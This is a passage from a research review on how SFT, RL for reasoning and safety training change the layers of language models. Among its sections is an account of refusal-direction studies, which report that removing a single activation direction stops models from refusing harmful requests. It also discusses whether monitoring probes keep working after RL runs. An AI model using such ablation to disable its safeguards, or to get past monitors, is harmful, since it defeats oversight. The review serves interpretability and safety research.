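Training only the last block worked badly. OLMo2-1B scored 13.5% that way and 19% when LoRA covered every block. Training only the first block also gave low scores, 22% for the 13B model and 25% for the 32B model. With ten blocks instead of five, OLMo2-13B was tested on ToxiGen, which involves toxic statements. It scored 47.7% after training the fifth block and 38.2% after training the last.

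The advantage of the middle layers is less certain than the table suggests. Picking the best of several selections after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, and for the two larger models the gain was only three points. The 32B model also scored lower than the 7B model, which is odd for a mathematics test and suggests that these runs didn't show the larger model's full ability. The poor results from the last block are more convincing because they recur across tests and model sizes.

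So the layers that changed most when the whole model was trained were among the worst to train alone. Lee and colleagues succeeded in training only the last quarter of BERT, but on different tasks. A few late layers can convert information that is already present into a label, but they have little depth left to work through a new kind of problem and can't change what the earlier layers supply.

### Is the greater change due to position?

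Billa provides the broadest evidence on where fine-tuning changes a network, from 240 runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but one was a recurrent network and another, Mamba, was a state-space model, which passes a running state along the text and has no attention. Billa recorded activations on 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way through the network, before and after training. The amount of change at each depth was the Procrustes distance, and a straight line fitted to the seven values gave a slope:

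$$\Delta(d)=\alpha d+\beta.$$

A positive $\alpha$ means that change increases towards the output. It was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs.

Some of those runs were bound to slope upwards. Billa froze the bottom half of the layers in 38 of them, and in another 38 gave each layer a learning rate 5% lower than the layer above. But 113 of the 114 runs that used neither setting also sloped upwards, so the pattern is real for these kinds of training.

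Billa trained the models on Wikipedia text rather than instruction data, using several objectives that included next-token prediction and contrastive learning. Contrastive learning pulls two encodings of the same sentence together and pushes encodings of different sentences apart. The slope tended to be steeper when the new objective differed more from the original one. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.513 for next-token prediction and 0.849 for one contrastive objective. SFT keeps the next-token objective, so it might produce one of the gentler slopes, but nobody has tested this with Billa's method.

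The depth of the change can vary even between ordinary classification tasks. *SliceFine* (2025), which trains only a small slice of a pretrained network, reports that the final layer's CKA stayed high for detecting paraphrases and duplicate questions. For sentiment and grammatical acceptability, CKA fell as the trained slice grew, especially in the upper layers.

One reason to expect an upward slope is that the training signal starts at the output. Training compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and backpropagation passes the error back through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight. The last layers receive this signal most directly. If their weights also get larger updates, they will change more even if the layers' role stays the same.

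All of Billa's runs used AdamW, which complicates this account because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A layer with gradients ten times larger therefore doesn't take steps ten times larger. Step sizes can still differ between layers, for example because steps shrink where successive gradients point in inconsistent directions. A step of a given size also matters more to a layer with small weights.

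### Giving every layer the same relative update

Billa's control removes these differences in step size. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Save a copy of all the weights.
2. Take an ordinary AdamW step.
3. For each layer, measure the size of the step and the size of the saved weights.
4. Stretch or shrink the layer's step until it is exactly one thousandth of the size of its weights.
5. Continue with the next batch of text.

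If $W_\ell$ are the saved weights of layer $\ell$ and $\Delta W_\ell$ is the AdamW step, the new weights are

$$W_\ell^{\text{new}}=W_\ell+\tau\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}\,\Delta W_\ell,\qquad \tau=10^{-3}.$$

Each layer still moves in the direction of its AdamW update, but all the layers move by the same proportion. If larger steps near the output fully explain the slope, the slope should disappear.

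It disappeared in some models and survived in others. These are the slopes for next-word prediction:

| Model | Attention and MLP | Ordinary training | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | one after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | one after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | in parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | in parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | one after the other | 0.219 | 0.099 |
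| Pythia-1.4B | in parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

GPT-2 and OPT use a sequential design, in which the MLP takes the residual stream after attention has added its output. Pythia and CodeGen use a parallel design, in which attention and the MLP take the same input and their outputs are added together. This difference seemed to explain the split among models with at most 350 million parameters. Across all the objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 sequential runs and 2 of 8 parallel runs. But above a billion parameters, both designs had a positive slope, and Pythia's was larger. There was only one run for each of the two larger models, which is too few to tell how the effect depends on size.

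The slope also leaves out a lot. The full set of distances for next-word prediction shows what happened in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M:

| Depth | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, equal updates | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.07 |
| Pythia, ordinary | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
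| Pythia, equal updates | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Pythia's slope was zero, but its layers changed by different amounts. The change peaked at 40% of depth and fell on both sides. It was also about ten times as large there as in ordinary training, so the control produced a very different model as well as a different distribution of change across layers.

Without the final reading, GPT-2's slope under equal updates falls from 0.605 to about 0.11. Part of the jump at the end could come from the measurement, because widely used software applies a final rescaling step only to the last layer's activations before returning them. If Billa's readings were taken this way, a few very large coordinates could have hidden changes in earlier layers that became visible only at the end.

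Another weakness of the control is that it amplifies noise when it enlarges the steps of some early layers, because their signal is faint and noisy. Billa gives this as the likely reason why the slope often vanished with contrastive objectives. Noise in the early layers can therefore make the slope vanish even if the useful changes are still concentrated near the output.

The second weakness works in the opposite direction, because equal steps don't stop differences from accumulating in the residual stream. If $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream before training and $u'_k$ is what it adds afterwards, the difference after layer $\ell$ is

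$$h'_\ell-h_\ell=(h'_0-h_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}(u'_k-u_k).$$

A difference that arises in layer 3 is still present in layer 30 unless later layers cancel it. The relative difference can therefore rise with depth even if every layer's own contribution changes by the same amount, though it doesn't have to, because the residual stream also grows with depth. The same applies to Zhao and colleagues' CKA curves.

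For these reasons, a large change in the last layers is weak evidence of a new role. Some change is expected because those layers are near the training signal and inherit every change made below them. Billa's results don't rule out a real change of role, and the slopes that remained under equal updates may partly reflect one. Testing this would require an experiment on what the late layers compute.

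### The layers that change most and the layers that matter most

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, came closer to such an experiment. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Across models and tasks, the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

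Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find which parts of the fine-tuned models produced the answers. An edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. The method masks key words in the prompt and records how much each activation changes, then multiplies that change by a gradient that measures how sensitive the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer is to that activation. This gives a quick estimate of how much corrupting the edge would harm the answer. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges, which preserved at least 90% of each model's performance. The models did much worse when they corrupted those edges than when they corrupted 400 random ones.

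The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention patterns or representations had changed most. How much a layer changes, even near the output, therefore doesn't reliably indicate how important it is. However, Li and colleagues calculated importance only after fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same layers were already important in the base model.

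A further experiment suggests that fine-tuning alters components that other tasks depend on. Training a model on one task usually made it worse at a different kind of task, and performance dropped more when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components while training the rest recovered part of the lost performance. So fine-tuning had probably changed how those components worked, at least for the other task, even if their location stayed the same.

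*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA to compare a model's layers with one another and identify "change-point" layers, where the representation shifts. Fine-tuning was most likely to modify these layers. Where fine-tuning changes a model may therefore depend partly on the model's existing structure, as well as on a layer's distance from the output.

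### SFT compared with the steps around it

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tracks how individual neurons change during post-training, including SFT, in two open models, OLMoE and Instella. In both, a router picks the small feed-forward networks, called experts, that process each token. The study scores each neuron by the total size of what it adds to the residual stream on a set of texts, which depends on how strongly the neuron activates, how much weight the router gives its expert and how large the neuron's output weights are. It then ranks the neurons in each layer by this score and compares the rankings between successive checkpoints.

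| Transition | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to SFT | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Steps after SFT | above 0.997 | above 0.997 |

These are median rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order. Most of the reordering after pretraining therefore happened during SFT. In Instella, SFT changed the ranking more than either of the two pretraining transitions before it. The average correlation was 0.849 for SFT, compared with 0.917 and 0.930 for those transitions. The changes after SFT also had little consistent direction. Measurements of the same change on different texts correlated at only 0.15 and 0.18 for Instella's two later steps, so much of the reordering after SFT may be noise.

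The importance of whole experts changed less than that of their neurons. Between the base and SFT models, the median correlation for experts was 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.91 in Instella. Some of the change in neuron rankings therefore happened within experts whose overall importance stayed similar, much as attention heads can swap functions within a layer.

The contrast with later steps might partly reflect how much training each step involved. A short run with a low learning rate will change few rankings, whatever its objective. The medians also combine all the layers, so they don't show whether the reordering during SFT was greatest near the output. A neuron's score measures how much it writes, so a neuron could keep its rank while responding to different inputs.

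## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning rearrange the layers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't seem to move mathematical reasoning to different layers, at least in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It changes some of what the layers compute, but studies disagree about whether that change is greatest in the middle of the network or near the output. It is uncertain how well these results apply to much longer training runs.

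Unlike SFT, RLVR trains the model on answers that it writes itself. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the model could already write all eight, a small adjustment is often enough.

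### The same critical layers before and after

The layer-removal profiles of Nepal and colleagues are the best evidence that the location stays the same. They tested base, instruction-tuned, distilled and RLVR versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The mathematics tests were 1,000 GSM8K problems and the 500 harder problems of MATH500.

Removing one critical layer lowered mathematical accuracy by 60–80%. This was layer 23 of 28 in the Qwen models, and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in the Llama models. The same layers were critical in the different versions of each model and at all five MATH500 difficulty levels. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, even the most harmful removal lowered accuracy by only 10–30%. The very first layers were a separate case, because without them the models couldn't write coherent text at all.

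The comparison is fairly clean for RLVR, since the developers of both RLVR models started directly from the base model. But DeepSeek built the distilled Qwen model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already undergone continued pretraining on mathematics. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this earlier step alone left only 2.3% of the weights unchanged. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of distillation, but the extra training makes the survival of layer 23 more impressive.

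Nepal and colleagues judged how well the versions matched by looking at the curves, without calculating a rank correlation like the one Tao and colleagues used for pretraining checkpoints. The sharp drop at layer 23 is clear, but the claim that the whole pattern of importance stays the same is less certain. The Llama versions also received different prompts, so small differences between their curves could come from the prompts or the training. The study covers only two model families, which is too few to establish a general rule.

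The profiles don't show whether the mechanism is stable too. Another of their experiments removed the attention and the MLP of each layer separately. In Llama's layer 18, the MLP accounted for almost all the damage, while in Qwen's layer 23 both parts mattered. But this experiment covered only the instruction-tuned models. Finding the same split in the base and RLVR models would have been some evidence of a stable mechanism.

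Nepal and colleagues also looked for a reason why these layers matter. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt into clusters at the first layer, grouped them again at every later layer, and measured the agreement as normalized mutual information:

$$\text{NMI}(C,D)=\frac{2\,I(C,D)}{H(C)+H(D)},$$

where $I$ is the information the two groupings share and $H$ is the entropy of each. On mathematics, agreement with the first layer fell sharply at layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama, which are the regions that contain the critical layers. They suggest that these layers relate different kinds of token to one another, such as numbers and operators. This analysis used a single prompt of 14 problems with solutions, and they call it exploratory.

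The sample answers suggest that these layers have a narrower role than reasoning in general, since each model set up the problem correctly without its layer but made an arithmetic error. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, Qwen without layer 23 correctly calculated a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division of 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 also set up the problem correctly, but calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

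### One RLVR run at thirteen checkpoints

A layer could keep its place while its representation of a problem changed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such a change in the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B at 13 checkpoints from step 200 to step 2,600 of its RLVR training. Over this period, the model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

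Bangera and Gupta planted a mistake in an early step of the model's correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and had the model continue from there. At each checkpoint, they trained probes to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the originals by their activations. The main probe used layer 11 activations at a number in a later step that depended on the altered one. Its AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across checkpoints, a range smaller than the uncertainty of a single measurement. Results were similarly flat for two other kinds of mistake.

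They also probed every layer at five of the checkpoints. The AUC stayed within their margin for noise at 16 of 17 layers, counting the initial token vectors as layer 0. The exception was layer 13, where the changes had no consistent direction. The flat result at layer 0 is uninformative because the probe did no better than chance there. The signal was clearest at layer 6, where the AUC averaged 0.983 and varied by only 0.008. The AUC varied more near the output, by 0.033 to 0.073 in layers 11–16 compared with at most 0.020 in layers 1–10. Part of this difference is measurement noise, which was also greater in the late layers.

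The largest change appeared at the final answer. A classifier for telling early checkpoints from late ones reached an AUC of 0.93 on the answer token but was close to chance on the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the output but did not change the representation of arithmetic mistakes.

This is good evidence that the information stayed available, but the first checkpoint comes 200 steps into RLVR, so the comparison misses any earlier changes, which could be most of the total. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in another model, about 86% of the strengthening of internal features had happened by step 50.

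Bangera and Gupta also trained a new probe at every checkpoint. They expect a probe from the base model to work on later checkpoints, but they didn't test this by applying an old probe to a new checkpoint, which Tsatsos did for distilled models. A linear classifier couldn't tell the checkpoints apart on the reasoning steps. This is encouraging because it makes a large shift in the average activation unlikely, but the classifier can miss a rotation that would make an old probe fail.

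### Late layers or middle layers?

Du and colleagues did include the model from before RL. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its RL checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction in every model. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer.

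Most of the features that RL strengthened concerned presentation, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the marks around formulas. This fits the reward, which the model earned only if its answer was both correct and in the required format. After 600 steps, the share of answers that met both conditions had risen from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format had risen only from 27.5% to 30.8%. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the last layer of the original model, without any RL, the shares were 19.2% and 33.3% respectively, so changing only the last layer was enough to reproduce most of what this short run achieved.

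These figures may overstate the late layers' share of the change. They come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, where the format of the answer is likely to matter most. As with SFT, a difference near the output may also have started in much earlier layers.

RL also seems to have affected the arithmetic itself. Du and colleagues identified a group of features that the trained model needed for calculation. Removing them lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% but had almost no effect on tests of logic and general knowledge. Artificially activating the same features in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that RL had added in that comparison. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but gradually faded in the original. So RL may have taught the model to sustain a computation it already had, without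 moving it to different layers.

Other studies of small Qwen models find the change in different layers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) finds that GRPO training reorganized Qwen2.5-1.5B most around layer 12 and left the early and late layers comparatively stable. After training, the middle layers represented progress through a game more clearly but held weaker information about the current turn. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares the attention heads in the circuits that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B uses before and after training. GRPO added a few heads to these circuits, scattered across the layers, while SFT added many more, mostly in the middle and late layers.

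These results don't necessarily conflict. A game with several turns might require the model to track different things than a mathematics problem with a strict answer format does. The studies also use different measures, and a small change in a feature's average activation is quite different from a new head in a circuit. But together, the results make it hard to defend a general claim that RL acts only on the last layers.

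### Transplanting and freezing layers in vision-language models

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a change confined to part of the network. It studies three training recipes for models that answer questions about images. All three started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and applied SFT, then RL. After RL, the model's reasoning tokens attended more to the image, mainly in the middle and late layers.

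To find out which layers produced the improvement, they divided the 28 layers into early (0–9), middle (10–18) and late (19–27) blocks and copied blocks from the RL model into the SFT model. One test used text-only mathematics problems. Another, which they call vision-to-reasoning alignment, counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly both from the image and from a written description of the image. The table gives the change from the SFT model in percentage points, with alignment first and text-only reasoning second.

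| Layers taken from the RL model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4 / +3 | +5 / +1 | +3 / +4 |
| Early and middle | +8 / 0 | +4 / +4 | +2 / +3 |
| Early only | +2 / −5 | +10 / +19 | 0 / +4 |
| Middle only | +3 / +2 | +6 / −4 | +4 / +5 |
| Late only | +3 / −5 | +4 / +4 | +2 / +3 |
| All (the RL model) | +6 / 0 | +8 / +2 | +3 / +7 |

Li and colleagues emphasize the first row, because copying the middle and late layers improved both scores in all three recipes. But copying the early and middle layers improved five of the six scores and left the other unchanged. The largest gain in the table, 19 points in reasoning, came from copying only the early layers in the MMR1 recipe, and that hybrid did far better than the full RL model. Many of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since a score near 80% on 500 problems has a standard error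 of almost 2 points.

The transplants show that part of the RL improvement can remain in a model whose other layers never had RL. As with the block swaps in OLMo2, this suggests that the directions connecting the blocks changed little. The transplants are much weaker evidence that the improvement is specific to the middle and late layers.

Li and colleagues then repeated the RL training of OpenMMReasoner with one block frozen at a time. They conclude that preventing changes to the late layers eliminates the gains. Their scores don't support this:

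| Model | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, all layers trained | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

RL on all layers raised the alignment and reasoning scores by 8 points each. With the late layers frozen, alignment rose by 6 points, the smallest gain of any frozen run, and reasoning still rose by 8. With the middle layers frozen, reasoning rose by 12, more than with full RL. On the three image benchmarks, freezing any one block did not consistently lower the scores, and RL itself lowered one of the scores. The frozen runs also used smaller batches and shorter answers than the original recipe, so small differences from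 the full RL model are hard to interpret.

The freezing results fit the critical-layer study quite well. When Li and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the original vision-language model, mathematical reasoning depended mostly on the late third of the network, which is also where the critical layer 23 sits in the text-only Qwen. Yet reasoning improved just as much when those layers were frozen during RL. Training can improve a skill without changing a layer essential to it, since better input from earlier layers may be enough.

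### How many weights change

RL changes relatively few individual weights, and these are spread throughout the network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after RL or preference training. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% for SFT. The unchanged share was similar in nearly every layer. Only the normalization weights stood out, because they hardly changed.

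The gradients are also spread fairly evenly across layers. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that under GRPO the 30% of layers with the strongest gradients carry 35.7% of the total, only slightly more than an equal share, and cites a figure of more than 80% for SFT. Wu and colleagues also found in *Sparsity Curse* that RLVR updates in the main layers didn't depend on depth. The final matrix that turns activations into token scores changed little under RLVR but considerably under SFT. So even if activations change most near the output, RL doesn't necessarily train mainly the last layers.

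Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights mattered for the training. They repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the new model scored slightly higher on MATH500, at 72.2% compared with 69.8%.

The small share of changed weights is partly a result of how computers store them. Models usually run in a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only about the first two or three digits of each weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that an update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to register:

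$$|\Delta w|\gtrsim\frac{|w|}{256}.$$

For a weight of 0.01, the threshold for changing the rounded value is about 0.00004. A typical RL step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so crossing the threshold would take around 13 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same afterwards. The full-precision copy of the weights kept during training still accumulates these small updates.

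The count also depends on the definition of "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues ignored changes below 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by almost 10% without being counted. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scaled the threshold to each weight's size. For DeepScaleR, a small model trained with GRPO on mathematics, they found 54% of the weights unchanged, while Wu and colleagues' fixed threshold gave 77%. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

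Even so, RL does change models less than ordinary SFT, probably in part because of where the training text comes from. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Training on text to which the model already assigns high probability requires less adjustment, whether or not the method is RL.

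Zhu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by measuring how much training rotates the input and output directions that each weight matrix amplifies most. SFT rotated these directions noticeably, while RLVR left them almost in place. This is reassuring for a monitor that reads a strong signal, but a probe for a rare property may depend on a direction that the matrix barely amplifies, and RLVR made most of its changes in those directions.

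Different RL runs also tend to change the same parts of a matrix. In one layer, two runs from the same starting model both changed about 58% of the weights that either had changed, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. But Wu and colleagues found that the updates from separate runs were nearly at right angles at every layer, so the runs may change many of the same weights by different amounts and in different directions. A monitor that still works after one RL run could fail after another run from the same checkpoint.

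### Longer and larger runs

Longer RL training changes more of the network's weights. Zhu and colleagues found that only 38% of weights stayed unchanged in ProRL, which was trained with RL for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The share was 36% in its successor and 46% to 54% in three other RL models from the same starting point. The broader mix of tasks could explain part of the difference, but Wu and colleagues also saw the unchanged share fall steadily during RL in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

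DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model with 671 billion parameters, seems to be a counterexample. Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps. But that figure uses the fixed threshold, so it may be too high and isn't directly comparable with ProRL's. In a smaller model whose training they followed, the unchanged share fell at first and then levelled off at about 80%.

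Layers don't necessarily take on new roles as more of their weights change. In Zhu and colleagues' own run, the rows and columns with the most changes at step 240 still had the most at step 1,200, although the total number of changes had grown. This suggests that longer training may mostly extend an early pattern. Longer training can still improve the model's ability. When Du and colleagues continued RL for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a much larger gain than in their short run.

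None of these studies ran a layer-removal test on ProRL or DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so it is unclear whether layer 23 would remain critical after thousands of steps or the model would learn to spread its arithmetic over several layers. The evidence also comes mainly from mathematics, and RL may affect other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, differently.

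## Do preference and safety training add new mechanisms, and at what depth?

Base models mostly lack a direction for refusing harmful requests, and safety training adds one. In OLMo-2-1B, where one researcher compared all the main released stages, the direction is already present after SFT. Preference training then hardly changes it, although refusal seems to depend on it more afterward. The evidence on depth is less consistent, partly because the experiments measure different things. Some point to the middle layers and others to the last few.

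Refusal is a useful test case because base models refuse relatively little, so researchers can watch the behavior appear. Safety monitors also often measure it.

### The refusal direction

To find the refusal direction, a researcher gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and records the activations at one layer just before the model starts its answer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

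$$\rho_\ell=\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}.$$

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that, in each, a single direction in the activations mediates refusal. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

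The subtraction gives a direction for any model, even one that never refuses, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and wording. That direction counts as a "refusal direction" only if changing it changes how often the model refuses. A single direction is also a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distinct directions that produce different styles of refusal.

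### From the base model to the final checkpoint

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tracked the refusal direction through five released checkpoints of the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B: the base model, SFT, DPO, a first round of RLVR and the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint, Labunets estimated the direction from 60 harmful prompts and measured how much removing it reduced refusal.

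The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction made a negligible difference. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all the prompts. Removing the direction reduced refusal in all four, but much less after SFT than after DPO and the later stages. Yet the direction itself hardly changed after SFT, staying closely aligned with the final model's direction across the layers and similar in length. In the final model, the directions from layers 7–10, in the middle of the network, had the largest effect on refusal.

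It is unclear why removing the direction had a larger effect after DPO if the direction was nearly the same. Later layers may have come to depend on it more, or the SFT model may have had other ways of producing refusals that further training weakened. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a similar gap for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing an SFT version's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 79%, while doing the same to Meta's Instruct version cut them from 98% to 1%. However, the Instruct version may not have been trained from that SFT version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

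Labunets similarly warns that OLMo's training stages differ in data and length as well as method, so comparing them can't show which difference caused a change. Labunets also tested each direction on the same prompts used to estimate it, and the effect might be smaller on new ones. The base model could also have a refusal mechanism that this way of estimating a direction doesn't find.

### Why refusal training produces one main direction

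Labunets traces the direction to the opening words of the refusals in the training data. Suppose the model is learning to begin its answer with token $r$. If $w_k$ is the unembedding vector for token $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it, the gradient of the loss at the last layer's activation $h$ is

$$\nabla_h\mathcal L=\sum_k p_k w_k-w_r.$$

Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards $w_r$. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", every example pushes the activation towards the same vector. Backpropagation then carries this signal to the middle layers.

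To test this, Labunets took small training steps on single examples and recorded how the activations at layer 7 moved. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards other answers moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these movements only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity (ignoring sign) of 0.56, though this is far above chance.

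In another experiment, Labunets trained the final OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1 to 16 different openings for the refusals. Each run stopped once the model refused about 60% of the questions. With more openings, the activations behind refusal spread over more directions, especially from the middle layers upwards, and removing a single direction did less to stop the refusals. So the shape of the mechanism depends partly on how the example refusals begin, which is a superficial feature of the training data. The derivation covers only SFT and the first token, so it may not describe what DPO or RLHF does.

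Developers can also create several directions on purpose. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a training method for doing this in three Llama and Gemma models. In each final model, seven or eight of the directions found during training were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Two or three of these could each make the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests when added alone.

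### How much of this does the base model already have?

*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a direction taken from the chat version also controlled refusal in the base version, so chat training seemed to strengthen an existing mechanism. LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, was an exception.

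The exception matters because later base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot answers in their pretraining text. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* also points out that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 was trained on unfiltered web text. Such base models don't reliably show how a model behaves without the influence of safety training.

Refusal directions transfer poorly from base models to post-trained ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* estimated a refusal direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had very little in common with the directions in the post-trained versions. Adding it to the Instruct version made the model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding the SFT version's direction made it refuse 98%. Adding the base direction to the SFT version made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it there did not reduce refusals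 of harmful requests. The study found similarly limited transfer in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, where the chat direction had worked on the base version.

These results are compatible if the base model's later layers can already turn a certain direction into a refusal, but harmful requests rarely activate that direction. The difference in means would then mostly reflect the topic of the requests, and safety training would add the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it. This is only one possible explanation, and testing it would require tracing this link layer by layer in both checkpoints.

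### Different training methods, different circuits

The OLMo stages build on one another, so they can't show what each method would do on its own. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with three methods. Ordinary SFT used 16,000 everyday requests and 4,000 safety prompts. Reasoning-augmented SFT added written reasoning about whether a request was harmful. The third method, ORPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate SFT stage. It needed different data, 11,179 prompts built from the same safety dataset.

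In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other methods. SFT and ORPO gave the most similar directions, and reasoning-augmented SFT gave the least similar one. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. Nguyen and colleagues don't count the components the circuits share, so these similarities are the best available guide to how much the circuits overlap.

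Relative to the size of the activations, the SFT and ORPO directions were longest at layers 22–27 of 32 in Llama and 22–30 of 36 in Qwen. With reasoning-augmented SFT, the direction grew gradually with depth in both models. Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching to find the single component with the largest effect on refusal:

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
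| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | attention head, layer 30 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 32 |

Llama was the only model in which the training method changed the type of the dominant component. Even there, the attention head that dominated after SFT worked against refusal under all three methods, with an effect of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning-augmented SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. In Gemma, many components had similar effects after SFT and ORPO, and their ranking changed a lot when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, so it matters little which component ranked first.

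The late-layer results in the table are weak evidence that those layers determine whether the model refuses. Nguyen and colleagues first copied the whole residual stream, one layer at a time, from a run on a harmless request into a run on a harmful one. Near the output, the copied stream includes everything the earlier layers wrote, so the effect is almost certain to be large. They then searched for components only in the five layers with the largest effects.

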